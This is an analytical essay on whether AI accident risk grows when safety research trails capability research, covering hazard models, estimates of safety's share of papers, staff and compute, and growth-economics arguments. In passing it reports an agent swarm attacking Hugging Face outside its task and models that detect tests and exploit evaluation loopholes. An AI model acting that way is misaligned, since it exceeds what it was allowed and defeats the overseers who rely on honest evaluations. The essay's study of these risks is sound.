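# Does the risk of AI accidents rise when safety research gets less effort than capability research?

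## What the claim says and what must be true for it to hold

An AI accident is unintended harm from an AI system. It can range from a wrong answer that wastes someone's afternoon to a lasting loss of human control over the system. Capability researchers try to make AI systems able to do more, such as write longer programs or work for days without supervision. Safety researchers try to make the systems behave as intended, detect when they don't, and limit the damage. Many researchers and some heads of AI companies believe that accidents become more likely when safety research gets less effort than capability research.

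The claim depends on assumptions about engineering and about how companies behave, and it can fail if any one of them is false.

### Which harms count as accidents

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that the prevailing division of AI risks into accidents and misuse is incomplete. They give a faked video made for political disruption as an example of misuse, and a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes as an example of an accident. In a third example, AI could make missile submarines easier to track, which could lead a state to fear for its nuclear deterrent and escalate first in a crisis. This would be neither an accident nor misuse, because every system would have worked as designed and nobody would have abused one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such risks structural because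 they come from the competitive or social situation that the technology creates.

Structural pressures, such as competition, can also contribute to an ordinary accident. In early 2018 an Uber test car killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The death was an accident, since nobody intended it, but it fits the claim poorly because the car already had the technology to prevent it.

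Some writers would not call harm caused by negligence an accident. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took it to mean that much of the risk of catastrophe may come from negligent but unintended events, which fall somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that when a company deploys a product, the word "accident" does not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah's usage is more practical here because a definition that left out negligence would leave out the cases in which a developer had skimped on safety.

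Other authors classify the risks differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its malfunctions category, which runs from unreliable answers to loss of control, closely matches accidents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) has a category for misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not want, and treats accidents as something that makes every kind of risk worse. Under the definition above, accidents include harm from misalignment and attacks that AI agents mount without anyone asking them to, even if those attacks look like crimes.

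### From Bostrom to Amodei

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea behind this claim in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He called it differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of the others. He returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that even if people cannot stop a technology from arriving, they may be able to influence what arrives before it, and that a society is better off if the protection arrives before the danger.

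*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, examined accidents in ordinary machine learning. It defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and it listed research problems that engineers could start on at once. For instance, a cleaning robot should not knock over a vase to cross the room faster, or cover up a mess to earn its reward. The paper did not show that doing too little of this research would lead to more accidents.

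Three texts from 2026 make the current version of the claim, and they differ more than they first appear to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) states that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, and it calls for public and private funders to spend more on safety so that it keeps up. Its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, limited it to research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful".

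The *International AI Safety Report* is more guarded. It makes no policy recommendations, but it states that a fast pace can pressure developers to put speed before risk management. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, went a little further in the press release, which AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. He described as "a critical challenge" the gap between technological advance and the ability to implement effective safeguards.

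Amodei now runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, and his version of the claim is about relative speed. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough by itself, and that developers must also slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He calls this pacing and says that it does not mean a halt to training. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. Amodei has commercial interests in how any slowdown works, since Anthropic sells these systems, and he notes that critics have accused it of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. His essay is best read as an argument from someone well placed to know the systems,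 and it contains no measurement of how accidents vary with safety effort.

### The argument in five steps

Nobody in this literature sets the reasoning out quite so formally, but the versions share a skeleton:

1. More capable systems can do more harm when they fail.
2. Preventing those failures takes knowledge that does not come free with capability.
3. Research produces that knowledge.
4. With too little research, the knowledge falls short of what the systems require.
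5. That gap raises the hazard, which is the probability per unit of time that an accident happens, given that it has not happened yet.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei argues that a similar swarm with the same degree of misalignment and more capability could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm could be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Arnold and Toner (2021) had reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *AI Accidents*. They expected the harm from accidents to grow as fragile systems moved into cars, power plants and hospitals, so it would depend on where people install a system as much as on how capable the system is. Step 1 would be false if more capable systems failed so much less often that total harm fell, or if they were good enough at containing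 one another's failures. Amodei gives the second possibility some weight. In his November 2026 follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he counts well-directed AI among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

Step 2 is the easiest for a sceptic to challenge. A system that understands instructions better will, other things equal, misunderstand them less, and companies have commercial reasons to sell products that work. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues themselves report that doubts about reliability are holding back the adoption of AI agents. If capability research removed most failures on its way to better products, the shortage of safety research would matter little. However, the *International AI Safety Report* describes a problem that grows with capability. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and find loopholes in evaluations,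 so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Bengio and colleagues also find that current techniques reduce failure rates, though not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. This shows that the knowledge is incomplete today, but not whether further capability research would complete it as a by-product.

Step 3 requires that research can supply the missing knowledge, which may depend on when the research is done. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their alignment would have taught researchers little. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, safety productivity (how much a unit of safety research lowers the hazard)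 depends on having capable models to study, and safety research relies on some capability research. An early slowdown would then reduce the risk less than a late one. Step 3 would fail if the problem resisted research altogether, or if developers learned mainly from accidents in use.

The claim also requires that developers use the results of safety research in their products. Bengio and colleagues concede in the Singapore document that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. The Uber brake is a smaller example of the same problem. A larger research budget would do little to prevent accidents like these, because the methods already exist but aren't being applied.

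Step 4 fails if the requirement is small, or if AI systems come to do safety research with so little human effort that a few people can direct a great deal of it. Step 5 depends on how developers and others respond to a gap. A company that knows its methods are inadequate can hold the system back or keep it away from hospitals and power grids, and then the gap does no harm. Other people can also prepare to absorb failures. The 2026 Singapore paper gives this "societal resilience" its own section because prevention had shown gaps. But developers may respond to better protection by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation, and this would cancel some or all of the safety gain.

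Even if all five steps hold, a correlation between research budgets and accidents would not be enough to establish the claim. Competition can lead a company to cut its safety research and, separately, lead its engineers to disable a safeguard. Accidents would then rise as the safety budget fell, but restoring the budget would not turn the safeguard back on.

### Share, amount, speed and distance

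People who discuss the claim often confuse four quantities. The safety share is the fraction of research resources (papers, staff, money or computing power) that goes to safety research. The much-quoted figure of about 2 percent of AI papers is a safety share. The absolute amount is how much safety research there is. The rate of progress is how quickly that research produces usable knowledge. The distance is the gap between that knowledge and what systems at the current level of capability require.

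The share of researchers working on safety can fall while their number rises. If a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 and the safety share drops from 5 to 2 percent, the number of safety researchers rises from 50 to 200. Critics could correctly point to the smaller share and companies to the fourfold increase, but neither figure shows whether 200 people are enough.

That depends on how hard the problem is. Take two imaginary technologies, each with 1,000 researcher-years of work behind every new generation of systems:

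| | Safety share | Safety research (researcher-years) | Requirement (researcher-years) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is cheap | 2% | 20 | 15 | 5 to spare |
| Safety is hard | 40% | 400 | 600 | 200 short |

A technology can be safe even if only a tiny share of its research goes to safety. That share is evidence about accidents only when combined with an estimate of how much safety research the technology needs, and nobody has a good estimate for advanced AI.

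Whether the distance grows or shrinks depends on how fast the requirement rises compared with safety research. Suppose the requirement rises by 30 units of safety knowledge a year while research adds 20. The distance then grows by 10 units a year, even though safety research is making steady progress. If developers slow down until the requirement rises by only 15 units a year, the distance shrinks by 5 a year with no extra safety researchers. Amodei wants both a slower rise in the requirement and more safety research. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he expects a slower pace to let companies put more resources into alignment, testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Of the four quantities, the distance matters most to the argument, but it is also the hardest to observe because capability and safety knowledge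 have no common unit.

### From hazard to probability

To say how much more likely an accident becomes, researchers borrow a tool from the statistics of survival and machine failure. Write h for the hazard. Adding it up over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of at least one accident in the period is then

P = 1 − e^(−H)

The formula comes from dividing the period into many short intervals. The chance of getting through one interval safely is 1 minus the product of the hazard and the interval's length. As the intervals shrink, the product of these chances approaches e^(−H), so the probability of an accident is 1 − e^(−H).

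With a hazard of 1 percent a month, H over a year is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Adding the monthly hazards would give 12 percent, which is close. Over ten years, H is 1.2 and P is about 70 percent, while addition would give an impossible 120 percent. Halving the hazard cuts the one-year probability almost in half, to 5.8 percent, but lowers the ten-year probability only to 45 percent. The hazard doesn't have to be constant. If it rises evenly over the year but still averages 1 percent a month, H and P are unchanged.

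In these terms, the claim is that, at a given level of capability, the hazard falls as safety knowledge rises. Amodei assumes this in his November essay, where he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster and says that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint is partly fair, because it is easy to accept that choices change the hazard, but how far they can lower it is an empirical question. How much a slower pace helps also depends on whether danger builds up while a system is in use (state hazard) or comes with each advance to a more capable one (step hazard).

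A hazard figure means little without a threshold for how bad an accident must be to count. Suppose a system fails 1,000 times a year and one failure in a million does more than a billion dollars of damage. For accidents of that size, H is 0.001 a year and P is 0.1 percent. Suppose its successor is more capable and fails just as often, but one failure in 10,000 does that much damage. H rises to 0.1 a year and P to about 9.5 percent. To bring P back to 0.1 percent, the developers would have to cut failures from 1,000 a year to 10.

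## How much research effort goes to safety

The claim assumes that safety research gets less effort than capability research. Nobody keeps complete accounts for the field, so people estimate the safety share from papers, staff, money or computing power, and their estimates range from about 2 to 12 percent. Much of the variation comes from how they define safety research, and some comes from what they compare it with.

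### Papers

The best-known estimate is that safety makes up about 2 percent of AI research. It comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University data project based on a database of hundreds of millions of scholarly articles. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers released about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, and output grew by 312 percent over that time, or about 33 percent a year. Safety's share remained small because the rest of AI research was growing too.

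ETO counts an article as safety research if the work aims to make AI systems perform their intended functions in real use with minimal harmful side effects. Analysts labelled a sample of articles by hand, and ETO then tested simple rules, many based on keywords, for predicting which articles the analysts would pick. It kept a rule only if at least 74 percent of the articles the rule flagged were about safety. It applied these rules to a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on the resulting rough labels, and ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in the database. The classifier flags some articles wrongly, so ETO asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates.

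The definition, which ETO made "broad by design", is the bigger source of uncertainty. A paper on racial bias in a loan-scoring model would count, and so would one on whether a chatbot can deceive its supervisors. ETO also includes explainability, user training, and robustness (a system's ability to cope with unfamiliar or hostile inputs). It excludes general improvements in accuracy and most work on privacy. Someone who worries mainly about loss of control would count far fewer articles. On the other hand, the database omits articles published only in Chinese and unpublished company research.

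In 2026 ETO moved its window forward to 2019–2024. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives no new safety share, but other ETO figures allow a rough estimate. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. The announcement lists nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10 percent of English-language AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. The safety share would then be about 2.8 percent. The rise from 2 percent may not be real, because the estimate relies on rounded figures and ETO had improved its data on authors and research fields.

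ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, together accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 through 2026. A language model sorted each one by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It placed 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, in the safety class.

| Year | Safety papers | All other papers | Safety share |
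|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

The safety share at these conferences rose about 25-fold in seven years, while ETO's figures suggest it barely moved. Much of this difference is due to timing, since about nine in ten of the conference safety papers date from 2024 or later, and ETO's figure of 2 percent is an average over a period that ended in 2023. From 2019 to 2023, the conference share was just under 1 percent. This is lower than ETO's figure, as expected, because the conference count uses a narrower definition of safety that puts fairness, explainability and false statements by chatbots in other classes.

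The two counts also cover different kinds of research. Most conference papers are about machine-learning methods, whereas ETO's total includes many articles that apply AI to other fields. A radiologist who trains a model to find tumours has little reason to write about whether advanced AI will escape human control, but she also does little to make AI more capable in general. ETO's figure of 2 percent therefore doesn't mean that the other 98 percent is capability research.

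The conference count is inexact, partly because the boundary between safety and reliability is fuzzy and a paper's title and abstract don't always settle where it belongs. Part of the rise may come from authors using the word "safety" for work they would once have described differently. The count also misses a lot of safety work that appears only in workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts. It found just 9 papers on AI control, the study of how to prevent damage from a model that may be misaligned.

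Safety's share of papers can rise even as the gap between the number of safety papers and other papers widens. In 2019 the conferences accepted 2,692 papers that were not about safety, and in 2026 they accepted 10,980. Over that period, the number of other papers for each safety paper fell from 299 to 11, but other papers outnumbered safety papers by nearly four times as many in 2026 as in 2019.

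### People

Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, identified 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) relied on this estimate in her Mint column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, because AI companies declined to say how many of their employees work on safety.

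Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It considered a broad range of people, including those with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who are typically outsiders paid for finding flaws. But it would miss anyone whose safety work leaves no public trace. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimate was too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the estimate of 119 safety staff "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risk.

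The objection is reasonable, although it would be stronger with a number. The comparison is also flawed because the 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and others who do no research. If half of them were researchers and engineers, and all 373 safety staff belonged to that half, the safety share of technical staff would be 6.8 percent. If Glass.ai had also found only one in three of the people who work on safety, the share would be about 20 percent. The true share could therefore be several times the published one, but safety staff would still be a minority.

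Estimates for the whole field are no firmer. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018, and six times as many by 2025. A September 2025 tally of organisations also gives about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research, with another 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, up from an estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. A curve fitted to the data puts growth in the technical workforce at 21 percent a year.

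That tally counts 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, a third of the number Glass.ai found six months later. Hiring may explain some of the difference, but definitions probably explain more, because Glass.ai also included people who keep the systems secure or protect users' mental health. The tally also relies on guesses about how many people at each organisation work on safety, and it lists one organisation twice.

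More seriously, a tally of safety organisations leaves out people who study safety at places that don't specialise in it. The conference papers suggest that this group is large. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a visible link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. The search missed some links, but most of the recent growth in safety papers seems to have come from researchers the tally would not count.

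### Money and computing power

Philanthropic and government funders publish many of their grants, but the leading AI companies do not publish comparable accounts of their safety spending. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of the field, gave roughly $50 million to AI safety in 2023. That year the British government set aside £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's 2023 spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter, or about $433 million every four days.

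These numbers indicate the scale of spending, but not the share that goes to safety. Anthropic's computing bill covers serving customers and some safety research, whereas grants pay largely for people. Outside funding could look tiny beside company spending even if the companies devoted much of their research to safety.

Several people have proposed a minimum share for safety. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, calls on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (2026), by a forum user called ptd, asks for a quarter of computing power once models reach a certain score on an index of capability. ptd takes the figure from nuclear plants, where safety often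 accounts for 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. This is a weak basis, because the cost of a reactor's containment and backup pumps is little guide to how much research an unsolved problem needs. ptd defends the proposal mainly as a politically realistic first step and calls it obviously not enough.

Neither proposal is based on an estimate of how much risk the money would remove, although the economist Charles Jones has tried to calculate how much spending the risk would justify. An advantage of a minimum share is that outsiders could check whether companies met it, if the companies published the figures.

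OpenAI's Superalignment team shows why it matters whether outsiders can check a company's commitments to safety research. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to that point, to be used over four years. If the company's total then grew fourfold, the same amount would be only 5 percent of the new total. Within a year, according to Mint, OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left. Leike said as he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Outsiders could not check how much of the promised amount it had received.

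In September 2026 Anthropic published figures for the share of its AI research compute that went to safety in a sample week. The share was about 6 percent overall and 12 percent for research carried out by AI itself, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Infobae's Spanish-language report, *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), says the week ran from 13 to 20 July and that safety meant work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations.

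A small share of a very large budget can still be a lot of money. In late 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure. If half of that went to research, and 6 percent of the research half went to safety, safety would get about $1.2 billion a year, many times what Open Philanthropy gave to the entire field in 2023.

One week is a small sample, and a large training run could easily change the proportions. Compute also tends to understate safety effort. Infobae reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training a large frontier model. A team could spend months studying a small model's internals and use less compute than a few hours of such training. A company might therefore have 15 percent of its researchers working on safety but report that safety uses only 6 percent of its compute.

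Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company would expect its numbers to shift if developers agreed to slow down together. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. OpenAI said in the same week that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. Those reports should help people count failures, but they don't measure the effort that goes into preventing them.

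Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a more ambitious scheme in which every developer would log all its computing jobs, sort them by purpose and publish the totals. In their illustration, capability research takes 66 percent of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. They concede that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to game it. They think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent. Such an audit could confirm a drop from 66 to 20 percent, but it might not reliably detect a rise in a company's safety share from 6 to 8 percent.

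### Work that serves both ends

All these measures require someone to decide which work is safety research, and some work is hard to classify. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model to predict these judgements, then adjust the original model so that its answers get high scores from the second. Researchers worried about safety helped develop the method to get AI systems to do what people want when nobody can write that down as a formula.

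The method was also very good for business. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The smaller model followed instructions better and made up facts less often, which is a gain in safety. It was also far more useful, and OpenAI used a similar method to make ChatGPT.

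Counts of safety research differ in how they classify work that also advances capability. The conference count classifies 457 papers on alignment training as safety research, a fifth of all its safety papers. Without them, the overall safety share would fall from 4.2 to 3.4 percent. The count also includes 657 safety papers on interpretability, which may help engineers improve a model's performance by showing them how it works. Soni reports that Anthropic, by contrast, counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, which is why the company calls its figures conservative.

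How a company classifies research that serves both safety and capability can change its reported safety share more than any counting error. Suppose a company spends 6 percent of its research compute purely on safety, 20 percent on work that serves both, and 74 percent purely on capability. It could honestly report a safety share of 6 percent if it counts the mixed work as capability, 26 percent if it counts it as safety, or 16 percent if it splits it evenly.

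The effect on accident risk of research that serves both safety and capability depends on whether it narrows the gap between what is known about safety and what the systems require. Training on human feedback made models at a given level of capability better behaved. It also made them attractive enough for hundreds of millions of people to use, and the resulting revenue helped pay for more capable models. So even if the method counts as safety research, it may not have narrowed the gap.

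### When AI systems do the research

Headcounts are becoming a worse measure of effort because AI systems now do much of the work. Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic's model Claude collaborated on more than 90 percent of the company's AI research and led 26 percent, up from 1 percent in March. It did none of the research fully autonomously.

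If the agents were divided the same way as the compute for AI-run research, about 3,600 of them would have been working on safety, or about 30 for each of the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found at Anthropic. An agent is not equivalent to a researcher, and compute is only a rough guide to where agents work. Still, a safety team could produce several times as much as it did a year earlier without adding staff, and a headcount would not show the increase.

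Agents can raise the output of capability teams as well as safety teams. If they multiply both by the same factor, the safety share doesn't change, though the amount of each kind of research grows. In Anthropic's figures, safety makes up a larger share of AI-run research than of the company's research as a whole. This could mean that agents are helping safety research more. It could also mean that the company gives safety projects to agents because those projects need less compute than a training run, which would raise the share even if agents were no better at safety work. How far AI systems can be trusted with alignment research is a separate problem.

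Staff can also move quickly. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects in November 2026, so Glass.ai's estimate for the company was out of date within nine months. Many of those employees may also have kept their old job titles, in which case a LinkedIn search would have missed them.

### Which versions of the premise hold up

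The evidence that safety research gets less effort than capability research is strong, because only very large errors could reverse that conclusion. Glass.ai would have had to miss nine out of ten safety staff for them to make up even a third of the workforce at the four companies. At Anthropic, safety would reach half of research compute only if another 44 percent went to mixed work and all of that work counted as safety. The evidence from papers is weaker because many papers outside the safety category have nothing to do with making AI more capable.

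The common claim that safety research is falling further behind is probably true in absolute terms, since the gap in conference papers has widened and companies' spending on computing has risen sharply. But the best available trend data don't show safety's share of research falling. The share at the leading conferences has risen every year since 2021, and ETO's figures show no decline. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is right that investment in capabilities outpaces safety efforts if "outpaces" means "is larger than". Whether that investment is also growing faster is unclear, because no company has published its safety budgets or safety's share of its compute over several years.

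The growth rates give some reason for concern. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, while the technical safety workforce grew by about 21 percent a year up to 2025. People and compute are different inputs, and AI agents may fill much of the gap. But if safety research depends on human judgement that agents can't yet supply, it will be hard to expand nearly as fast as compute budgets.

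None of these data show how much safety research advanced AI needs, so they can't establish the strongest claim, that safety research gets too little effort.

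## Models of economic growth and risk

Growth economists ask how much consumption a society should give up to make its technology less dangerous. Their models cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI, so they include misuse and war along with accidents. They count only human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. But they contain the strongest formal argument that faster progress could make people safer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has used one of these models to estimate how much safety spending the risk from AI would justify.

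### Why richer societies buy more safety

*Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) models a society that divides its researchers between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) applied a similar model to existential risk, in which researchers either raise consumption or add to a stock of safety technology. In both models, the share of research devoted to safety rises as people grow richer, if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough.

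Economists use a number, γ (gamma), to measure how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person consumes more. If c is the person's consumption, that value is proportional to c^(−γ). When consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2. An extra year of life, however, becomes more valuable as people get richer, because they can enjoy more in it.

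The table combines the two. Each entry is the value of a year of life, measured in years of the person's own consumption. A consumption of 1 is the level at which life is barely worth living.

| Consumption | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 7 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 15 |

Suppose a researcher could either raise everyone's consumption by 1 percent or save a fixed number of lives. When γ is 2, the value of saving the lives, relative to that of the extra consumption, more than doubles as consumption rises from 4 to 8, so it makes sense to move researchers to safety as incomes rise. When γ is 0.5, a year of life is never worth more than two years' consumption, so rising incomes soon stop being a reason to move more researchers. Most macroeconomic estimates put γ between 1 and 2.

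The two models differ on whether growth is itself dangerous. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that growth in Jones's main model is merely less valuable than safety and competes with it for inventors. In Aschenbrenner's model, a larger economy carries more risk in any given year, other things equal. The risk therefore rises while people are poor enough to prefer growth, and falls once they are rich enough to put most of their effort into safety. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some think pollution follows one as countries industrialise. Aschenbrenner concluded that we may be living in a "time of perils", able to destroy ourselves but not yet willing to devote enough resources to preventing it.

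In this model, safety research can take up a growing share of society's effort and still fail to keep up with the danger. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner noted that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

The forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward* describes a more basic objection from the philosopher David Thorstad. Aschenbrenner's model ties the hazard to consumption, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. Without the link to consumption, the model gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall.

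Rising wealth also shifts effort toward safety only slowly. Safety's share of papers at the leading machine-learning conferences has grown far faster than incomes, so something other than wealth must explain most of that increase.

### The argument for faster progress

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that if any dangerous technology already exists, faster progress can reduce total risk because it brings technical solutions sooner and makes people rich enough to want more safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

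They gave the full mathematics in a 2024 version of the paper. Start with state hazard alone, which builds up with time. Write A for the level of technology, h(A) for the hazard at that level, and v for the speed of progress. The cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ h(A) dt = ∫ [h(A) / v] dA

Each level of technology adds its annual hazard, multiplied by the years society spends there, to the cumulative hazard H. Doubling the speed of progress halves those years. Suppose technology passes through three levels with hazards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05 percent a year, then reaches one with almost no hazard. At 20 years per level, H is 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.09, and the probability of catastrophe is 8.6 percent. At 10 years per level, H is 0.045 and the probability is 4.4 percent. People at the first level would reach the most dangerous period 10 years sooner and might blame the faster pace, even though it almost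 halved the total risk.

The argument only works if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If it settles at any fixed level above zero, the cumulative hazard H grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. A permanent halt to progress has the same problem. For example, a hazard of 0.1 percent a year adds up to an H of 1 over 1,000 years, which means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe.

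Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore needed a reason for the hazard to fall, and they found it in wealth. In their model, society can consume up to A but chooses to consume only a fraction x of it, giving up the rest for safety. The hazard is

h = k · A^α · x^β

where k sets the overall level of danger, and α and β describe how strongly the hazard responds to technology and to the fraction consumed. Take α = 1 and β = 2, the values in their simulation. If technology doubles and people consume all they can, the hazard doubles. If they keep their consumption where it was, x halves and the hazard also halves. Safety is affordable in this model because β is larger than α, and a society that gave up all its gains in consumption could always become safer. Thorstad's objection has less force here, since the hazard now depends directly on technology.

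Trammell and Aschenbrenner then calculated the best policy for a planner who gives the future less weight than the present. At first the planner gives up no consumption, and the hazard rises. Later she gives up more and more, and the hazard falls. If γ is above 1, it falls fast enough to leave some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is eventually certain.

Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and assumes growth of 2 percent a year and a present hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The hazard peaks around 2049, and the chance of surviving from 2024 onwards is about 65 percent. A sudden leap of 10 years' worth of technology raises that chance to about 65.7 percent.

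The gain is small, and the hazard falls very slowly. With these numbers, its long-run decline approaches 0.4 percent a year, so halving the hazard would take about 170 years. AI developers are debating whether to slow down by a year or two. A mechanism that works over generations offers little guidance on that choice, especially if most of the danger comes from a few advances in quick succession.

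### When hazard rises faster than the rate of experimentation

Step hazard is the risk that comes with each advance, so moving quickly through dangerous levels doesn't necessarily reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that step hazard per year is proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed of advance and ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard responds to speed. Each advance takes time proportional to 1/v, so the hazard per advance is proportional to v^(ζ−1).

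If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard per year but halves the number of years, so the total hazard doesn't change. Jones made this assumption in his 2016 "Russian roulette" model, where each new technology carries its own chance of disaster, however many technologies people develop at once. Doubling the speed doubles the hazard per advance if ζ is 2 and cuts it by about 29 percent if ζ is 0.5.

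At values above 1, hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. Faster growth then increases the risk from the advances themselves, according to a passage in the 2025 paper that the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes. According to the same passage, the safest growth rate may then be finite, but it remains above zero as long as there is any state hazard.

A small calculation makes this concrete. Let a be the state hazard per year and let step hazard per year be b·v², so that ζ is 2. For an advance that takes one year at today's speed, which we set to 1,

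H = a/v + b·v

The safest speed is the square root of a/b times today's speed. If a is 0.002 and b is 0.008, H is 0.010 at today's speed and 0.008 at half that speed. At a quarter of today's speed, H rises back to 0.010 because society spends longer exposed to the state hazard. If the two values are swapped, the safest speed is twice today's. In this model, whether it is safer to slow down or speed up therefore depends on a and b, which nobody has measured for AI.

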